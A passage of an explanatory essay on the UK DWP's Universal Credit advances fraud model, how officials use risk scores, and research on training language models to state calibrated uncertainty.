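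Foxglove does not name the algorithm, but it is almost certainly the Advances model. DWP describes the same two safeguards in its public record of that model, and in July 2025 called it the only machine learning model it had deployed at scale. However, Foxglove describes a score for each person claiming a benefit, while the Advances model scores only requests for an advance. The findings therefore should not be taken as reassurance about DWP's other tools.

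The model influences whose request gets a review, even if Foxglove is right to conclude that it does not influence the outcome of a caseworker's review. In 2024-25 it referred people aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of people aged 35 to 44, and non-UK nationals at 2.27 times the rate of UK nationals. Employees refused about the same proportion of referrals from both nationality groups, so the referrals were about equally reliable for each. Even so, foreign claimants were more than twice as likely to have a legitimate request held up. Hiding the score from staff cannot prevent this. DWP said it would retrain the model to reduce the differences by age and nationality.

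The figures are more reassuring on Foxglove's original concern. The model referred claimants who had reported an illness at 0.37 times the rate of those who had not, though DWP cautions that reporting an illness is not the same as legally having a disability.

Withholding a score also makes it harder to reuse for other purposes. DWP told Foxglove that the score is "not used to inform or influence any other fraud and error activity". Dutch officials, by contrast, reused their benefit model's scores in other investigations.

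### What the mix costs and what it measures

DWP does not publish how many low-risk requests it mixes in, but the example of 100,000 claimants shows the trade-off. Staff check 6,300 flagged people and find 1,400 wrong payments. To disguise the flag completely, the agency adds 6,300 people without one. Staff then do twice as much work but find only about 40 more wrong payments, and about another 6,260 people go through a check they did not need. If the agency adds only 700 people, the extra work is small, but nine out of ten referrals are still high risk, so staff may come to treat any referral as a flag.

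For advances, the burden on each low-risk claimant is probably modest. A review typically delays payment by a day, and before DWP introduced its data-driven controls, everyone had to attend an appointment in person.

In return, DWP gets a fairer test of the model, because staff cannot make it look better by being stricter with high-risk requests. For a similar reason, medical researchers keep doctors from knowing which patients received the real drug. The low-risk cases also show roughly how much fraud the model misses, which DWP could not learn from flagged cases alone.

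DWP says that it combines random samples of high- and low-risk requests "in equal proportions", and that fraud is 2.9 times as common among high-risk requests as in the combined sample. If half of that sample were high risk, the ratio could hardly be above 2. Let H and L be the rates of fraud in the high- and low-risk groups. Then

H ÷ ((H + L) ÷ 2) = 2H ÷ (H + L), which is at most 2

DWP therefore probably samples the same fraction of each group, so that the combined sample resembles requests in general. If so, the share of all fraud the model catches is 2.9 times the share of requests it flags. It would catch 14.5 per cent of the fraud by flagging 5 per cent of requests, and 29 per cent by flagging 10 per cent. In both cases it would miss most of the fraud, even though it is, as DWP puts it, about three times as good as random selection.

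The sample of low-risk cases has to be large to measure this well. In the invented agency, 0.64 per cent of unflagged claimants receive the wrong amount, so a check of 1,000 of them would find about six. Allowing for chance, finding six would be consistent with about 200 to 1,200 wrong payments among all 93,700 unflagged claimants. Even a large sample would measure refusals by staff, which are not the same as fraud.

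DWP also cannot tell from the mix whether hiding the score was worthwhile, since no employee sees it. It could find out by showing employees the score for a random selection of requests and comparing the refusals with those for requests where the score stayed hidden.

### DWP's position in late 2026

*What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the model directly saved less than £5 million over three years, or at most about £714 for each of the roughly 7,000 refused requests. DWP did not say whether this exceeded the cost of the tool, but credits its wider controls with preventing far more fraud.

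DWP's most senior official wrote to MPs in July about an assessment of the model's effectiveness, and the Public Accounts Committee published the letter in September (*Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). In August the IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights, closed its inquiry with no further action (*DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026).

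In October the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion had been upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The government's answer, published by UK Parliament, gave none of these figures, because DWP does not use models to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. DWP has published ratios between groups for the Advances model, but readers cannot work out from a ratio of 0.97 between two nationalities whether staff refuse 5 per cent of the flagged requests or 50 per cent.

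DWP is now testing a model on a larger task, choosing which Universal Credit claims to review. IBTimes UK reported in November that DWP had promised staff would make every decision, but that promise alone is a weaker safeguard than the design for advances. Reviewers in the existing Targeted Case Review programme know that the department considers their claims to be at risk, so the referral itself would flag a claim even if DWP hid the score. If DWP mixed in randomly chosen claims, reviewers could infer less from a referral. DWP could also measure how much better the model is than chance, although reviewing a whole claim is probably more work than checking one advance request.

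### Judging first and seeing the score later

Showing the score later lets the official form a view before seeing it. Douglas County's child protection teams worked this way, and the score almost never changed their decisions. No team saw the score first, however, so it is unclear whether the order was the reason.

A 2021 experiment by Riccardo Fogliato, Alexandra Chouldechova and Zachary Lipton tested whether it matters when people see an algorithm's risk assessment. Participants read a defendant's profile, estimated the probability of rearrest and gave a yes-or-no prediction. Some saw the assessment along with the profile. Others made their own prediction first, then saw the assessment and could revise. The researchers found no clear difference between the two groups in accuracy or in the rates of false positives or false negatives.

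*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the data and found a difference that accuracy alone did not show. It measures reliance as the share of disagreements in which a person follows the AI. People can do badly by following the AI too often or too rarely, or by following it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases.

Suppose two officials each disagree with a model about ten cases. For each official, the model is right in seven cases and the official in three, and the files contain enough evidence to tell whether the model or the official is right in each one.

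| | Follows the model | Ends up right | Lost by following too much or too little | Lost by following in the wrong cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First official | 7 times, including 2 where it is wrong | 6 of 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Second official | 4 times, always where it is right | 7 of 10 | 3 | 0 |

The first official relies on the model exactly as often as she should but still does worse than if she had always followed it. The second makes no mistakes when she follows the model, but she follows it too rarely.

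In the reanalysis of the rearrest experiment, people who judged first came closer to relying on the algorithm the right amount, but they were slightly worse at telling when to follow it. This fits the original finding that accuracy hardly changed. The reanalysis is less certain than a direct measurement because it has to infer what people who saw the assessment immediately would have predicted alone.

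The same reanalysis covers the law school test questions from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, the study in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer. Participants relied on the AI somewhat too much, but this hurt their performance only slightly. Most of the shortfall came from misjudging which of its answers to accept. If officials behave similarly, helping them recognise when a score is likely to be wrong would achieve more than making them generally more sceptical.

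Asking officials for a probability rather than a yes-or-no prediction may also help. In the rearrest data, participants with access to the algorithm estimated probabilities better than people without it, but their yes-or-no predictions were only about as good. An agency could have officials record a probability estimate before they see the score and make the decision afterwards.

Officials who judge a case before seeing the score can also cling to their first impression and make less use of a good score, as Pennsylvania's court practitioners may have done with the drug offender. Showing the score later therefore works better for officials who have good evidence of their own, such as a screener who has just spoken to a child's teacher, than for those who have only a thin file.

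A recorded first judgement also shows the agency which decisions the score changed and, once the truth is known, provides the data on human accuracy that learning to defer requires. But officials who fear blame for going against a recommendation may still switch to it after recording a different view, and busy officials may enter anything to reach the next screen. An agency could reduce careless entries by revealing the score only when it differs sharply from the official's estimate. The official would then have a reason to reread the file, as one Douglas County team did after an unexpectedly high score.

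## Training models to state how uncertain they are

A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, can read a claimant's whole file and write an assessment of it. If it writes "this claim is fraudulent" when the evidence makes fraud only 60 per cent likely, the official starts from an overconfident assessment, however well designed the screen is. Developers can try to prevent this by training models to state their uncertainty accurately.

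### Why guessing pays

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. The model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, then gets further training that rewards good answers. When a question has a definite answer, this second stage often gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, and no guess can score lower than "I don't know".

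*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models that guess when unsure to students bluffing in an exam. The researchers asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. The tests that developers use to compare models encourage such guessing. Of ten popular tests the researchers examined, nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that gave that answer more often could fall in the rankings.

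### A penalty for false confidence

A proper scoring rule marks probability estimates in such a way that a forecaster gets the best expected mark by stating their real estimate. The Brier score, a common example, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. If a model has a probability p of being right and states q, its expected penalty is

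p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

Only the last term depends on what the model states, and it disappears when q equals p. For a model that is 60 per cent sure:

| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

The penalty for false certainty is large, but stating 50 per cent instead of 60 adds only 0.01. The penalty therefore discourages large errors much more strongly than small ones, although a small error can matter to an agency with a cut-off at 55 per cent.

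A developer could not safely use this penalty alone, because a model could avoid it by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating 0 per cent confidence in it.

### Adding the penalty to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solve this problem by subtracting the Brier penalty from the usual point for a right answer. A model that states its true confidence then expects

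p − p(1 − p) = p²

When a model is 60 per cent confident in its answer, it receives an average reward of 0.36 for saying so, 0.20 for claiming certainty, and zero for giving a deliberately wrong answer instead. An answer that was 80 per cent likely to be right would raise the average reward for an honest statement to 0.64, so the model still gains by looking for the best answer.

The training works like this:

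1. The model reads a question and reasons about it in writing.
2. It gives an answer, then writes an analysis of how uncertain that answer is.
3. It states its confidence as a number from 0 to 1.
4. A program checks the answer against the known one and calculates the reward.
5. The training adjusts the model so that responses with higher rewards become more likely.

Damani and colleagues trained a small model on 20,000 questions that each required facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from many of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar sets, including science and school mathematics. Calibration error in this table is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, so 0.37 means an average gap of 37 percentage points.

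| Training | Right answers, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Right answers, unfamiliar questions | Calibration error, unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, plus a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

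The method almost eliminated the problem on familiar questions, with very little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, it halved the error left by ordinary training, but the average gap was still large, at 21 points. An agency that bought a general model and used it on benefit claims would be asking it unfamiliar questions unless someone had also trained it on such claims.

Asking a model to reflect more helped much less than training it with the penalty. When Damani and colleagues told the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty first, its calibration error on familiar questions fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the penalty had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis.

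Four papers from 2026 build on this approach. *RL-ARC* also uses the confidence a model expresses while it is still reasoning. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* has the model attempt each question several times and bases the target confidence on its success rate, so a question it gets right in seven attempts out of ten would have a target near 70 per cent. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* takes the confidence figure from the model's internal calculations instead of its words. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* trains models to reason about a range of possible answers. All four still need questions with known answers.

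### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues would change the tests themselves. Each question would come with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would cost t ÷ (1 − t) points. Answering is then worth

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. A 50 per cent target makes a wrong answer cost 1 point, a 75 per cent target 3 points, and a 90 per cent target 9. (The paper prints 2 for the 75 per cent target, but its own formula gives 3.) With a 75 per cent target, a model that is 60 per cent sure expects to lose 0.6 points by answering, so it should abstain.

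The instruction states the target, so a tester can give the same model several targets and check whether it answers less often and makes fewer mistakes as the target rises. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. Their paper proposes the scheme but does not train a model with it.

Confidence targets suit factual questions better than risk scores, because an official deciding whether to send a letter needs the probability itself. In the earlier example of 100,000 claimants, a flagged payment was 78 per cent likely to be right. With a 75 per cent target, the model could write "the payment is right" and leave out the 22 per cent chance that it was wrong. With a 90 per cent target, it would write "I don't know", even though 22 per cent was a good estimate.

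### Training on what readers conclude

A long assessment can mislead even if every sentence in it is accurate. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) therefore judges a text by its effect on a reader. The model writes a passage, a reader uses it to forecast the answer to a related question, and the model scores higher if the reader's probabilities are well calibrated. Collecting thousands of human forecasts would be expensive, so training uses simulated readers instead.

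The researchers then asked people to make forecasts after reading the finished model's text. These forecasts were better calibrated than those of people who read text from other models, and they were about as accurate as, or more accurate than, forecasts made with models trained for factual accuracy. Calibration also improved on scientific questions, which differed considerably from the training material.

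This approach is the closest of the three to the problem of institutions treating scores as verdicts, because a passage that leads readers to treat 60 per cent as certainty would score badly. However, the readers only made forecasts and did not make decisions about people.

### How well leading models judged themselves in 2026

The best models of 2026 were well calibrated on some tasks and badly overconfident on others. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state how sure they were. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25 per cent confidence. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was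 one of Google's newest models in the test.

A model's stated confidence can match its accuracy on one task and far exceed it on another. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether portraits were AI-generated in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), its average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. But in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of question answering, it stated about 98 per cent confidence and was right about 82 per cent of the time. In the same test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

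Overconfidence was far worse on research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems that it rated itself at least 50 per cent likely to solve. On the 87 problems that proved suitable, it gave itself an average chance of 61.7 per cent but solved nine, or 10.3 per cent. Stating 50 per cent every time would have earned a better Brier score. Choosing problems by the model's own estimates probably exaggerated the gap, because it favoured problems whose chances the model had overestimated.

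Its ranking was still useful. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75 per cent chance, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use the model's estimates to decide which problems to try first, but should not read them as probabilities.

### Language models as risk scorers

Unlike factual questions, many questions about people have no answer that a better model could find, because two people with identical records can turn out differently. A good model should then give a middling probability. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner tested language models on such questions in *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024), using software called folktexts that turns American census records into short written descriptions. They gave 17 models ten facts about a person, such as age and sex, and asked whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year.

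They obtained the probability in two ways. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so they offered "A" and "B" as answers and measured the probability the model gave to each. They also asked the model to state the probability as a number. The table shows some results for models that had been through the second stage of training, and for two conventional statistical models trained on 1.5 million census records.

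| Model | Calibration error, word probabilities | Calibration error, stated number | AUC, word probabilities | AUC, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Yi 34B | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Logistic regression | 0.03 | – | 0.79 | – |
| XGBoost | 0.00 | – | 0.90 | – |

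The language models ranked people fairly well without special training, but most of their probabilities were poor. With the A-or-B question, models that had been through only the first stage of training gave probabilities too close to 50 per cent. After the second stage, they gave probabilities too close to 0 or 100 per cent, even when the description contained too little information to justify them. Asking for a number instead usually produced better probabilities. An agency could therefore get very different risk scores from the same model and the same file, depending on whether its software requested a letter or a number.

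Some models were also miscalibrated by race. The largest gap was in Mixtral 8x22B, which gave Black people scores that were on average 17 percentage points lower than those of Asian people who were equally likely to have a high income. A lender using such scores would hold Black applicants to a higher standard. Most of the other models had much smaller gaps, and some first-stage models had gaps in the opposite direction.

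These models are now old, but later work has found similar problems. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that language models' risk scores were often too high or too low across the whole scale, although the most extreme scores tended to be the most accurate. In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026), a small model predicting what users in Luxembourg would like online was right 54 per cent of the time, but gave its wrong answers an average probability of 72 per cent.

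Language models have added little to predictions of reoffending. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024) found that they predicted reoffending in the Florida data no better than people or COMPAS did. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) used data from a sentencing trial and found that a language model's predictions explained nothing beyond what the defendants' existing records explained.

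Credit looks more promising, at least in simulation. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses invented companies whose chance of default can be calculated exactly. A hidden rule decides which companies default, and each memo describes a company but leaves out some of the facts that the rule uses. The true probability is the share of companies matching the memo that default. For example, a healthcare business with strong cash flow but limited access to refinancing during a downturn has a true risk of 12.3 per cent. A tester can therefore check each probability that a model states, which is impossible with real borrowers because each either defaults or does not.

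Of the 16 models that saw 25 past memos with their outcomes, Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest to the true default probabilities. GPT-5.6 Terra was best at predicting whether reviewers would accept a scientific paper, so here too the best model depended on the task. The companies in the default test followed a fixed rule, which makes them simpler than real borrowers.

Half of the 16 were "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. Developers train them specifically to be calibrated. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith et al., 2026) describes one that sends court documents to the right unit of a public legal office. It can choose "none of these", in which case the document can go to a person. An early version agreed with the office's existing language model on 91 per cent of documents, but this does not measure how often either was right.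 The paper, by employees of the software company Softplan, also cites a warning that swapping the definitions of "yes" and "no" changed about half of the answers given by Jev, the first commercial decision model.

### How people respond to "I'm not sure"

A calibrated statement of uncertainty helps only if readers respond to it. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, gave 404 people medical questions, some of them with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system less often and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

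These phrases did better than the Wisconsin court's general cautions, probably because they were about the specific answer being read. If a model added them to every answer, they would become another standard warning.

Long explanations can undermine a model's statements of uncertainty. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people overestimated how often a model was right when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. People were better at judging which answers to trust when the wording was changed to match the model's own confidence. An agency that asks a model for a full written justification of each score may therefore make the score more persuasive than the number alone.

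A percentage is more precise than "I'm not sure", but jurors and court staff who read one in earlier experiments often revised their estimates of risk without changing their decisions.

Professionals can also defer to a model on more basic questions than whether an answer is right. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) cites a randomised study in which expert analysts worked with AI agents instructed to favour certain methods. The analysts followed the agents' randomly assigned preferences in 86 per cent of choices, such as what outcome to measure. An analyst building a risk score could adopt a poor definition of risk this way, and the official using the score would not see that on the screen.

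### How qualifiers get lost

An official may read only another model's summary of a statement. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that when AI shortened the transcripts of Japanese medical videos, the shorter versions tended to lose conversational expressions of doubt, while formal ones survived better and sometimes became more common. A summary might therefore be more likely to drop the doubt from a claimant's "I think it was about £200, maybe" than from an accountant's "approximately £200", although both people are unsure.

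Some software has one model produce a probability and a second put it into words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine language models on the second task. Each model read a list of probabilities from a simulated prediction and chose one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". On average, all nine overstated how likely the event was. GPT-5.4 overstated it by only about one percentage point, and its phrases followed the probabilities closely. Most of the others were much smaller and made far larger errors.

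The models also had to describe how uncertain the prediction was, which matters because a 40 per cent risk might be based on 50 past cases or on 950. Every model, including GPT-5.4, mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" whatever the evidence. Giving them the summary statistics directly did not help, so the difficulty was choosing the words rather than doing the arithmetic.

A caveat can also appear in a language model's explanation but not alongside the risk score. Zhang and Coston asked language models to write code for predicting what would happen to children if nobody investigated their families. Investigators had helped some of the children in past records, so one solution is to train the predictive model only on children whose reports the agency screened out. Without a hint, newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic wrote suitable code in 23 per cent of child welfare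 cases. In another 57 per cent, they mentioned the problem in their explanation but did not fix it in the code. The resulting software would produce a risk score without the caveat, which would appear only in the developer's chat window.

Better instructions largely solved this problem. When the prompt specified what to predict, the assumption behind it and the method, 99 to 100 per cent of the code was suitable. For the newest models, a simple description of how the agency's decisions affected outcomes was nearly always enough.

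A qualifier is more likely to be lost when several systems summarise the same file in turn. If it has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each of three independent summaries, it has only a 51 per cent chance of reaching the official. An agency could avoid this by storing the probability, outcome and time period in separate fields that software copies without rewriting. AI-written explanations also need checking, as *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) recommends. The paper documents one that did not match the credit model it described.

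### What training leaves to the institution

Suppose better training corrects a model's estimate of the probability that a claim is wrong from 95 per cent to 60 per cent. An agency that stops payments above 90 per cent will now keep paying the claimant, but one that holds payments above 50 per cent will still hold her payments.

A lender can also undo good calibration by attaching a misleading label to the probability. *CredWise* (2026) calibrates a borrower's probability of default, then classifies anyone at 23 per cent or above as a predicted default. It separately labels 15 to 30 per cent "Medium Risk" and anything higher "High Risk". A borrower with a 25 per cent risk is therefore both a medium risk and a predicted default, although three out of four such borrowers would repay. The cutoff reflects the lender's choice about costs, but calling the result a "default" makes it look like a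 prediction about the borrower.

Training a model to state its uncertainty also cannot protect a claimant whose payments stop automatically when she misses a deadline. If her case file has only a box marked "suspected fraud", there is nowhere to record the model's estimate of 60 per cent.

Training can reinforce errors in an agency's records. Suppose staff refuse 60 of every 100 similar claims, but only 40 are wrong. If the developer trains the model to predict refusals, the Brier penalty will push it towards stating 60 per cent instead of the correct 40.

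These studies measured models' answers and probabilities, readers' forecasts, or people's choices in experiments. None measured whether an agency, court or lender made different decisions after a developer trained its model to state uncertainty more accurately. The trials in Larimer County and Utah measured real decisions, but they varied whether officials saw a score, not how the model was trained. A similar trial could randomly give caseworkers assessments from the old or the retrained model, then compare how many payments they stopped and how many of the stopped payments turned out to be correct.
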